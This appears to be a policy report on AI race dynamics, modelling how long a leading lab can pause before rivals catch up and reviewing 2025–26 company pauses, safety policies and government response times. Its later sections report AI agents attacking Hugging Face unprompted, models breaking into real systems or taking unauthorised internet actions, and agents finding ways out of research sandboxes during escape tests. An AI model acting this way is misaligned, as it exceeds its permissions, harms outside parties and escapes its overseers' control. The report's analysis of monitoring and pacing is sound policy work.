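News of a breakthrough also shows that the breakthrough is possible. Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb could work, and an AI laboratory that sees a rival's new model knows that the same result is achievable. It may also learn which methods to try. Gan's model includes this kind of diffusion, but in the capability models, learning the leader's capability doesn't make a follower more capable.

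This effect can reduce the lead that the news reveals. If the leader in the example announces its capability and this helps the follower halve the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. The news may also make the race more decisive by showing everyone which line of research works. For two equal rivals with an enmity of 0.9, a rise in *m* from 3 to 6 increases the chance of disaster from 26 to 63 percent.

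These drawbacks come mainly from revealing what a system can do and how it works. A company that tells its rivals it has paused training, or lets an inspector confirm that it has finished its safety tests, reveals much less that would help them catch up. This kind of information also helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back.

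## How long can a leader slow down if it knows the gap?

A leader that knows how far behind its rival is can use part of its lead for safety. It slows or stops the development of new capabilities, tests its systems and fixes the problems it finds, then speeds up again before the rival catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that knows it is ahead takes as much care as it can without losing. But that model doesn't include calendar time, so we can't use it to calculate how many months of safety work a lead allows. We can calculate this with Gan's model of catch-up time, at least for a simplified race.

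### From the lag to catch-up time

In Gan's model, the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by a fixed amount *a* each month. Diffusion from the leader also closes a fixed share δ of the gap *G* each month, so the follower gains more from copying when it has more left to copy. Its total speed is

*a* + δ*G*

When the leader halts, the follower closes the gap at this speed and slows down as the gap shrinks. It draws level after

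ln(1 + *u*) / δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt. The number *u* is the ratio of diffusion's contribution to the follower's progress at that moment to the contribution of the follower's own research.

To compare this with the calendar lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. At that speed it needed *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months to cover the ground between them, which is its lag. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

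(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is close to 1 for a follower that copies almost nothing, because the leader's halt barely slows it. The ratio rises with the amount the follower copied. It reaches 2 when *u* is 3.9, which matches Gan's example of a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time. In that case, diffusion would have supplied 80 percent of the follower's progress before the halt. The figure is 81 percent in Gan's full model, in which research accelerates as AI improves.

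The follower closes the gap more slowly as it catches up. In this example, the gap is six months of the leader's normal progress. The follower closes 4.1 of those months in the first half-year and the remaining 1.9 in the second. By the end, it is progressing at a fifth of its original speed.

Gan's illustrative figures for the lag and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The project's forecasters judge that the United States leads by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They point to China's use of American models and algorithms but don't show how they arrived at a year.

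ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some support for a figure of this size. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. Much of this rests on a calculation by IFP. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, reduces that lead by about half. The evidence for the size of this reduction is thin. The lag without copying is also not quite the same as the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that halts, because the rival could still learn from the leader's existing models.

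A follower that can do its own research has much less need to copy. In Gan's full model, a follower that trails by six months, copies nothing and has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. How long a leader can slow down therefore depends heavily on its advantage in chips, and estimates of that advantage vary widely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one and concludes that slowing down looks feasible. Jake Sullivan's guess that smuggling and remote access give China about 40 percent of Nvidia's output would put it closer to 2.5 to one.

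### Slowing instead of halting

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it moves at a constant speed ν, the gap drifts towards

(ν − *a*) / δ

The follower never overtakes if the leader's speed ν is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. This is because, when the two are close, the follower has almost nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research. A slower leader eventually loses its lead unless it finishes first.

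The table applies Gan's constant-speed formulas to the example with a six-month lag. It measures the lead in months of the leader's normal progress.

| Leader's speed | What happens to the lead | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Stays at 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | Shrinks towards 2.2 months | 6.8 months |
| A fifth, the follower's own pace | Shrinks towards zero | Almost none |
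| A tenth | Gone after 16 months | None |
| Halt | Gone after 12 months | None |

At a fifth of full speed, the leader barely stays ahead and would have no time to respond if the follower sped up. Gan's full model gives a more extreme example. At full speed, the leader devotes half of its computing power to capability research, but it could keep its lead by devoting under 1 percent. This is only because the calibration sets the follower's own research at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability.

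Suppose the leader is twelve months of normal progress away from a dangerous capability and wants an extra year for safety work. At half speed it gets there in 24 months, and its catch-up time never falls below about seven months. If it instead halts for a year and then resumes at full speed, it also takes 24 months and can choose when to have the extra time, but the follower has drawn level by the time the leader resumes. The leader would then pull away again.

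### What a better estimate of the gap is worth

Published estimates of China's lag are uncertain by months, which limits how long a careful leader can slow down. This report's own rough calculation uses Gan's constant-speed formula and assumes that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, which makes the catch-up time twice the lag. If the leader knows only that the lag is between three and nine months, the follower could take between six and 18 months to catch up. A leader that guards against the worst case can therefore slow down for only six months.

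If the true lag is six months, that leader uses only six of the twelve months it has. Narrowing the estimate to between five and seven months would let it use ten. The gain is larger still if the leader needs four months to restart its research, because it could then pause for six months instead of two.

For such a leader, only the lower end of the range matters. Each month that intelligence adds to the lower end is worth two months of safety work, but lowering the upper end from nine months to seven makes no difference. The most valuable discovery would be that the rival has no secret model much better than its public ones. A leader also knows how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones, which outsiders do not. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for these unreleased models.

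The catch-up time depends on how much the follower copies as well as on the lag, so a leader needs to know both. The table shows the catch-up time for different combinations of the two.

| Lag | Diffusion supplies 58% | Diffusion supplies 80% | Diffusion supplies 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | 13.5 months | 18 months | 27 months |

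A leader that knows the lag is exactly six months, but knows diffusion only to within this range, still has to plan for nine months. Gan instead fixes the catch-up time at twelve months and lets the lag vary from four to eight. A shorter lag then means the follower copies more (94 percent at four months and 58 percent at eight). If this assumption were right, a better estimate of the lag would not change how long the leader could halt.

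Halting would be a poor way to find out which assumption is right. Three months into a halt, a follower that began six months behind would still be 3.5 months behind if diffusion had supplied 80 percent of its progress, and 3 months behind if it had copied nothing. Nobody can measure a half-month difference. After six months the difference would be obvious, but a follower that had copied nothing would already have caught up.

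### Ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. They had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. The group thinks the United States could start alone, and it sets out four options:

- a temporary halt, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers
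- a rule that at least 70 percent of computing power goes to customers and 25 percent to safety research, with the code and results made public
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate for each company

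The paper would favor the risk limit if a government could run it well. This limit slows companies only when slowing makes them safer, and it saves most of the delay for the late stages, when AI is most dangerous but also most useful for safety research.

Gan simulated simple versions of all four, assuming the follower keeps racing. The scenario runs from the automation of machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table's first column gives the chance of catastrophe if the danger from both countries ends when either reaches that endpoint, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. The second column gives the chance if the danger lasts until both have reached it.

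| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its own risk under a monthly limit | 97% | 99% |

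These probabilities depend heavily on the scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's example figure of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the comparisons between them are more useful. A year's halt lowers the risk by 51 percentage points if the leader works on safety, but by only nine if it doesn't.

The risk limit and the older-models rule lead to worse outcomes than a full-speed race. Both slow the leader late, which lets a less careful follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. This is a serious objection to the option the AI Futures Project prefers, though Gan's version is cruder than the original. The AI Futures Project would set the limit at a level that keeps the United States ahead and relax it if China sped up. Relaxing it would help only if the United States saw China speeding up in time.

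The AI Futures Project's answer to the fear that China would win depends on warning in the same way. It argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It expects a US slowdown to slow China too, because China would have less to copy, and thinks China might choose to regulate its own companies. It also doubts that racing protects the lead, because American companies can't yet keep their models safe from foreign intelligence services. Time spent on security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

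ChinaTalk points to a measure that would use up less of the lead. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might hardly change. The delay would give more time for testing but wouldn't slow capability research, so it isn't pacing.

### Spending the lead or widening it

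Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that extra time has become useful. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he says, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. Today's models are strong enough, and the need for extra time has grown. AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

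Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wants the United States to keep its lead. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

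In Gan's example, the lead allows the United States to halt alone for at most a year. Halting for two years would require a wider lead or an agreement. A single company has less time. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's critical repost about Amodei's second essay, reports his view that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and the same ratio of two applies, it can halt for four months. It would lose its lead to that rival well before China caught up, which is a strong reason for the second step of his plan.

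Four months before Amodei called for pacing, his company had emphasised widening the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. One of its reasons is that a close race discourages safety testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate. It also notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

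Gan's formulas suggest how a wider lead could allow a slowdown. Cutting either the follower's own research or its diffusion by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the twelve-month catch-up time. If the United States halved the rate of diffusion and kept going at full speed, the follower would gradually fall from six months behind to twelve, and the catch-up time would rise to 24 months. But after ten months at full speed, the gap would have grown to only nine months. The United States could instead halve diffusion and immediately slow to 60 percent of full speed, which would hold the gap at six months.

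Diffusion may already be falling. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and that Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But a Chinese company can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and can train on those. Coding matters especially because it is the skill AI most needs to help build its successor.

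Widening the lead could also make the third step harder. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic expects a large American lead to give China a reason to negotiate, but the newspaper treats the policy of building that lead as evidence of bad faith. The missile race gives some reason to worry, since the Soviets built faster after learning how far behind they were.

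### Doubts about what a lead achieves

A leader that learns it has time to spare may not use it for safety. The physicists at Los Alamos worked as hard as ever after it turned out that Germany had no bomb. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, called an earlier Anthropic appeal for a slowdown "cost-free" rhetoric (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*).

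The charge fits less well now that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but its other commitments are modest. In November 2026 it promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. Even if dangerous AI were six model generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total twelve weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker, and six waits of that length would total 12 to 18 months. Research with older models would continue during the waits, so the real delay would be shorter.

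The AI Futures Project's 25 percent rule would partly address these doubts, because auditors could check how much computing power a company had used for published safety research, though they would find it harder to judge the quality of that research.

Others object to slowing down at all. President Trump rejected the idea in September 2026 on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with him. If a small advantage is decisive, a leader should hesitate to give up even a month. But diffusion weakens this objection, because a leader that slows down also slows its followers. Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour extending the lead to gain time but aren't certain that the benefits of pacing exceed the harm that badly designed rules could do.

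In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that a small advantage in models would become military dominance, or that it would last. He also asks why the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The results of Gan's simulations also depend on what a lead achieves. A year's halt spent on safety cuts the risk to 29 percent if the leader can end the danger from its rival by finishing first, but the risk is 94 percent if it can't.

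## What do AI companies do with knowledge of each other's progress?

An AI company that learns a rival is close or ahead can speed up, carry on as before, or slow down if it learns it has time to spare. Reporters have documented speeding up best. Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in December 2022. Three years later, as Goldman (2025) recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one over Google's Gemini 3 model. A company that heard about a rival and did nothing would rarely make the news, so these two cases probably make speeding up look more common than it is.

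### Two code reds

| | Google after ChatGPT | OpenAI after Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's release | 30 November 2022 | 18 November 2025 |
| Code red | Known to the press by 22 December 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| First major answer | Bard, announced on 6 February 2023 | GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025 |
| Time from the rival's release to the answer | 68 days | 23 days |
| Work that gave way | Other projects in research and in Trust and Safety | Advertising and AI agents |

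Google had little need of a technical warning. It had helped to pioneer some of the technology behind ChatGPT (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). But Google didn't know how much the public would like a chatbot, and it could only find out once people were using ChatGPT. It changed its plans when it did. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) describes executives who were cautious in public about new AI features, at a company that now feared for its search engine.

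Google could respond fairly fast because it had already done much of the research. According to 9to5Google, it reassigned teams to work on developing and releasing AI products until a conference expected in May. Some came from Trust and Safety, which deals with harmful uses of Google's products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. No earlier schedule for Bard is publicly known, so it is hard to say how many months sooner Google released it because of the alarm.

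There is better evidence that Google meant to shorten its safety checks. The Inquirer, citing The New York Times, reports that Google proposed a "green lane" to assess and reduce potential harms faster. In a presentation that the Times saw, Google also planned to let teams developing AI conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. A Meta employee told the Inquirer that colleagues had shared memos urging faster approval of AI products.

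These reports make it fairly clear what managers and staff wanted in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but not whether Google's reviews changed as a result. None of them gives the length of a review before and after the code red, or names a test that Google dropped.

OpenAI had more notice of Gemini 3. Google had released a new generation of Gemini each year since December 2023, so OpenAI could have expected another towards the end of 2025. The release pattern didn't indicate how good the model would be, and Gemini 3 went to the top of the industry's leaderboards. Altman's memo followed 13 days after the release. According to Sun (2025), The Verge's sources said that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for later in December and moved it forward to the 9th. It came out on the 11th, so any resulting speed-up was less than three weeks.

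Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). That is surely true of the model itself, which OpenAI could not have developed in the ten days after the memo, but the code red could still have led OpenAI to release it earlier.

The work OpenAI is known to have delayed was commercial. Altman told staff to put off advertising and AI agents, and The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push* describes a broader pause in non-core projects. None of these accounts mentions a safety test that OpenAI cut short. Some of the weeks OpenAI saved could still have come from testing, since The Decoder mentions reports from the spring of 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is a likely cause of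 that trend, but the trend is only weak evidence that OpenAI cut testing for GPT-5.2.

The alarm also seems to have been exaggerated. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that the launch did less damage than Altman had feared and OpenAI hoped to end the code red in January. GPT-5.2 might explain some of this, though it had been out for a few weeks at most. If the alarm was false, the known harm was a delay to advertising, and a company can justify such a small, reversible step on weak evidence. Google's proposed changes to its reviews would have been more dangerous if ChatGPT had turned out to be a fad.

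Both companies learned that a rival had moved ahead, and both sped up. Players in the race experiment also tended to take more risks when they were a step behind, though that result was fragile. A company that learned it was comfortably ahead would be a better test of whether knowledge makes companies careful, but hardly anything is on record about such cases. Amodei named no decision that resulted from Anthropic's early tracking of DeepSeek.

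### When a rival's position is written into a safety policy

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published policies that tie their safeguards to their own models' capabilities, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies have added terms that depend on what their rivals do, so what they know about a competitor now affects their safety decisions.

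In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements, presumably by relaxing them, if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promises to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

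The reasoning works best for misuse, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help a criminal with a cyberattack if he can already get that help from a rival's model without safeguards. It works badly for accidents. If a rival's agents break into other companies' computers, that doesn't make OpenAI's agents any safer, and a second careless company adds to the danger.

The trigger is a release, so a rumour about a secret model would not be enough. This makes OpenAI less likely to overestimate a rival, because outsiders can test a released model within days. Safeguards are harder to judge, because a tester can try to talk a model into misbehaving but can't see how closely the developer watches its users for suspicious activity. OpenAI could therefore judge a rival's capability correctly but wrongly conclude that its safeguards were weak.

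Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One worry is that if every company adopted it, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful developer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new version more broadly, arguing that it isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI specifies so little about the level of assurance it requires.

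Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

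Anthropic argues that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of this argument. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only under certain conditions. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the change was less abrupt than it looked.

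Uncertainty about a rival's progress has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI has to confirm something about a rival before it relaxes its safeguards, so it should keep them if it is unsure. Anthropic's reason to pause depends on having a lead, so it has less reason to pause if it is unsure of that lead.

Suppose a company considers a four-month lead significant and needs three more months to finish the safeguards for a new model. Its nearest rival is actually six months behind.

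| What the company believes about the rival | What it does under a lead condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, which is correct | Waits three months | It finishes the safeguards and is still ahead |
| Two months behind, an overestimate of the rival | Carries on without waiting | It goes without safeguards that it had time to build |

If a company's policy is to drop safeguards when a rival is close behind, overestimating the rival's progress leads it to drop them for no benefit. The company would keep them if it accurately found that the rival was far behind, but would drop them if it accurately found that the rival was two months behind. Better intelligence therefore makes such a company more careful only if the rival is in fact far behind, or if the company would otherwise have tended to overestimate the rival's progress.

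The company may well exaggerate its rival's progress, because it judges its own lead and earns more by going ahead than by waiting. The American air force had much the same motive during the missile gap. Early news is also unreliable, as the first verdicts on Kimi K3 showed.

Better intelligence about China might not change much, because a lead condition depends on the nearest competitor, which for an American lab is usually another American lab. If Amodei is right that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic would seldom have a significant lead over all its rivals, even if DeepSeek were far behind.

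Neither company appears to have withdrawn its clause since. Anthropic (2026) lists three later versions, up to 3.3 in May 2026, and mentions no change to the terms for pausing in its notes on them. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it to. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

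### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies stopped some of their most advanced work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Neither cited a rival's progress in its public explanations for stopping and restarting.

OpenAI acted first. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. The top level in OpenAI's framework, "Critical" calls for safeguards during development as well as before release.

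OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It gave three reasons, all concerning its own systems: the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its research.

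OpenAI wrote that the pause came at great cost and delayed frontier research. It estimated that the new monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI started the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and described the required safeguards.

Anthropic's reasons were similar. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, partly because an outside contractor had misconfigured the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the company's measures as a reaction to these events. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According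 to Reuters, it also stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them after adding safeguards.

Anthropic did this six months after weakening its promise to pause, without publishing a finding that it had a significant lead. A company whose promise to pause depends on having a lead can therefore still stop for other reasons, as Anthropic had pointed out in version 3.1.

OpenAI's second pause began on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network. Business Standard's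 *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will train frontier models "with no internet access" for now because of the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI again cited its own safety standards as the reason for pausing training and for holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

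Published reasons are only partial evidence of a company's motives. A company that restarted because a competitor was gaining on it would probably not say so, especially weeks after its agents had attacked another firm. Both companies also had reasons to look responsible to governments and customers. Still, the dates fit the stated reasons well. The stops followed incidents or test results within days or weeks, and OpenAI tied each restart to particular repairs.

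The pauses also did little to set the companies back in the race. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days, and some work continued throughout. If a company two months ahead of its nearest rival can halt for four months, as in the rough calculation from Gan's example, 25 days would use up about a fifth of that time. OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused at overlapping times in August, which would have reduced how much ground each lost, though neither gave this as a reason. Their behaviour is good evidence that a frontier company will stop for a few weeks when its own models alarm it, but we can't infer much from it about whether a company would halt for six months with a rival two months behind.

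### Using the time for safety

Before a company could use advance warning of a rival's progress for safety, someone else would need to confirm the gap between them, because the company has an interest in the answer. For unreleased models, outside evaluators would need the kind of access to both companies that Amodei's pacing essay proposes. They could then report only whether the gap exceeds an agreed figure, without revealing how either model works. Confirming that it does would support a pause and give the follower little help in catching up. But if the gap is not that large, both companies would learn that they are close, which is when companies take the most risk in the formal models.

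The company would also have to know what it wanted the time for. OpenAI knew this in August, when it had a set of research workloads to move into more isolated environments, starting with those for safety research. It allowed each workload to resume once it met the new standard. The leaders of the Manhattan Project had no such plan for the news about Germany. A company could decide in advance, for instance, to use three months of a confirmed six-month lead for particular tests.

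OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for its own models. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule makes stopping the default and limits how long staff can spend deciding whether to believe a warning and what to do about it, the stages at which many past warnings failed. A similar rule for news about rivals could allow weeks instead of minutes, and the default could be that the company keeps its safeguards unless someone shows that the rival is close.

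Even with a confirmed lead and a good plan, a company that pauses may lose ground if a competitor learns of the pause and uses the time to catch up. The company needs some assurance that the competitor will slow down too, or at least that it can't speed up unseen. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing" in a later account of its security incidents. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at a briefing on the August pause that it was important to start building tools for coordinating pauses "across labs and across countries".

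## What can a government do with a few months' notice?

A company alarmed by its own model can stop a training run the same day. A government that learns of a rival's progress has stronger tools. It can restrict chip sales, order weapons, negotiate or change the law, but most of these take longer because they need the consent of other agencies, Congress, contractors or a foreign government.

### How long responses have taken

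The table compares past responses with three amounts of notice. Its first row gives the published estimates, in months, that come closest to each.

| Response | Dated example | Time taken | Within 3 months? | Within 6 months? | Within 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimates near this length* | | | Open models trail closed ones by 4 (Epoch AI) | China trails by 6 (Sullivan), 7 (Epoch AI) or 8 (CAISI) | China needs 12 to catch up if the US halts (AI Futures Project) |
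| Testing a rival's model, with tests ready | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency assessment and briefing | First traces of the Soviet bomb to Truman's announcement, September 1949 | 20 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export licence for one chip | R1's release to the H20 rule, January to April 2025 | About 3 months | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Opening a diplomatic channel | US and China on AI, May to September 2026 | About 4 months | No | Yes | Yes |
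| Action against copying | White House accusation to technical advisory, April to September 2026 | 4.5 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing a rival's model, starting from nothing | DeepSeek's models, January to September 2025 | 8 months | No | No | Yes |
| Closing a gap in chip controls | First controls to the H800 ban, October 2022 to October 2023 | 12 months | No | No | Barely |
| Legislation | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Still a bill after 15 months | No | No | No |
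| Military procurement | Multiple warheads, first test to first missiles in service, 1968 to 1970 | 22 months | No | No | No |
| Arms control treaty | Senate's call for a mutual halt to the ABM Treaty, 1970 to 1972 | About 2 years | No | No | No |
| Protecting model weights | Proposed in 2024, still without agreed guidelines in August 2026 | Unfinished after about 2 years | No | No | No |

The times are only roughly comparable. Most run from when a problem became public, so they include the time officials took to believe the news and choose a response. The time for multiple warheads runs from a later point, when the United States was already testing them. All of them end when the government acted, which can be long before the action has any effect. An export rule leaves a rival with the chips it already has, as it left DeepSeek with its H800s. The time for the H20 rule is the least certain,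 because R1 may not have caused that rule.

The fastest responses relied on people and powers that were already in place. Even then, finished work can sit unused. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that by June 2026 the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models. They came out weeks or months after the models' release, even though the analysts had already finished their work. Remler wants Commerce to publish within 72 hours. The Kimi K3 results, a month later, took more than twice that long.

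Governments can open talks quickly, but they seldom reach agreements as fast. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), when President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI. In late September, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents. The two sides can use it to talk in a crisis, but agreeing on limits to what either may build would probably take much longer.

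Security for model weights has moved slowest. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the government to ensure that protections were in place before the most dangerous systems existed, since a theft could badly weaken any later response. Two years later, IFP was still asking the defence department, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines and test them in a government facility. A company can fix a particular vulnerability in days, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes far more work.

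IFP also lists three bills before Congress that would either require AI companies to report more about the models they use internally or protect employees who reveal dangers. The oldest is the whistleblower bill in the table. Congress can move much faster when the threat is public, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. A secret judgement that a rival is close to a breakthrough would give members much less reason to hurry.

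A given delay also uses up a larger share of the lead as the lead shrinks. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more when Washington introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Washington then took a year to extend the controls to the H800, which used up about a third of that lead. Today the estimates of China's lag in the table are all under a year.

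### Slowing the rival's copying

Some responses can give a government more notice. Action against copying, for example, should give the leader more time to respond to later developments, because a follower that copies less falls further behind.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation, the training of one model on a better one's outputs. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly took these from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

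Developers also distil models openly and with permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation. The agencies accept that the technique is legitimate in research but object to companies using it to take capabilities that American developers have tried to keep to themselves, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricking models into revealing proprietary information (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

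CyberScoop reports that the agencies treat distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that distillation also gets them capabilities sooner and more cheaply than their own research would. If both claims are right, a crackdown should lengthen the American lead.

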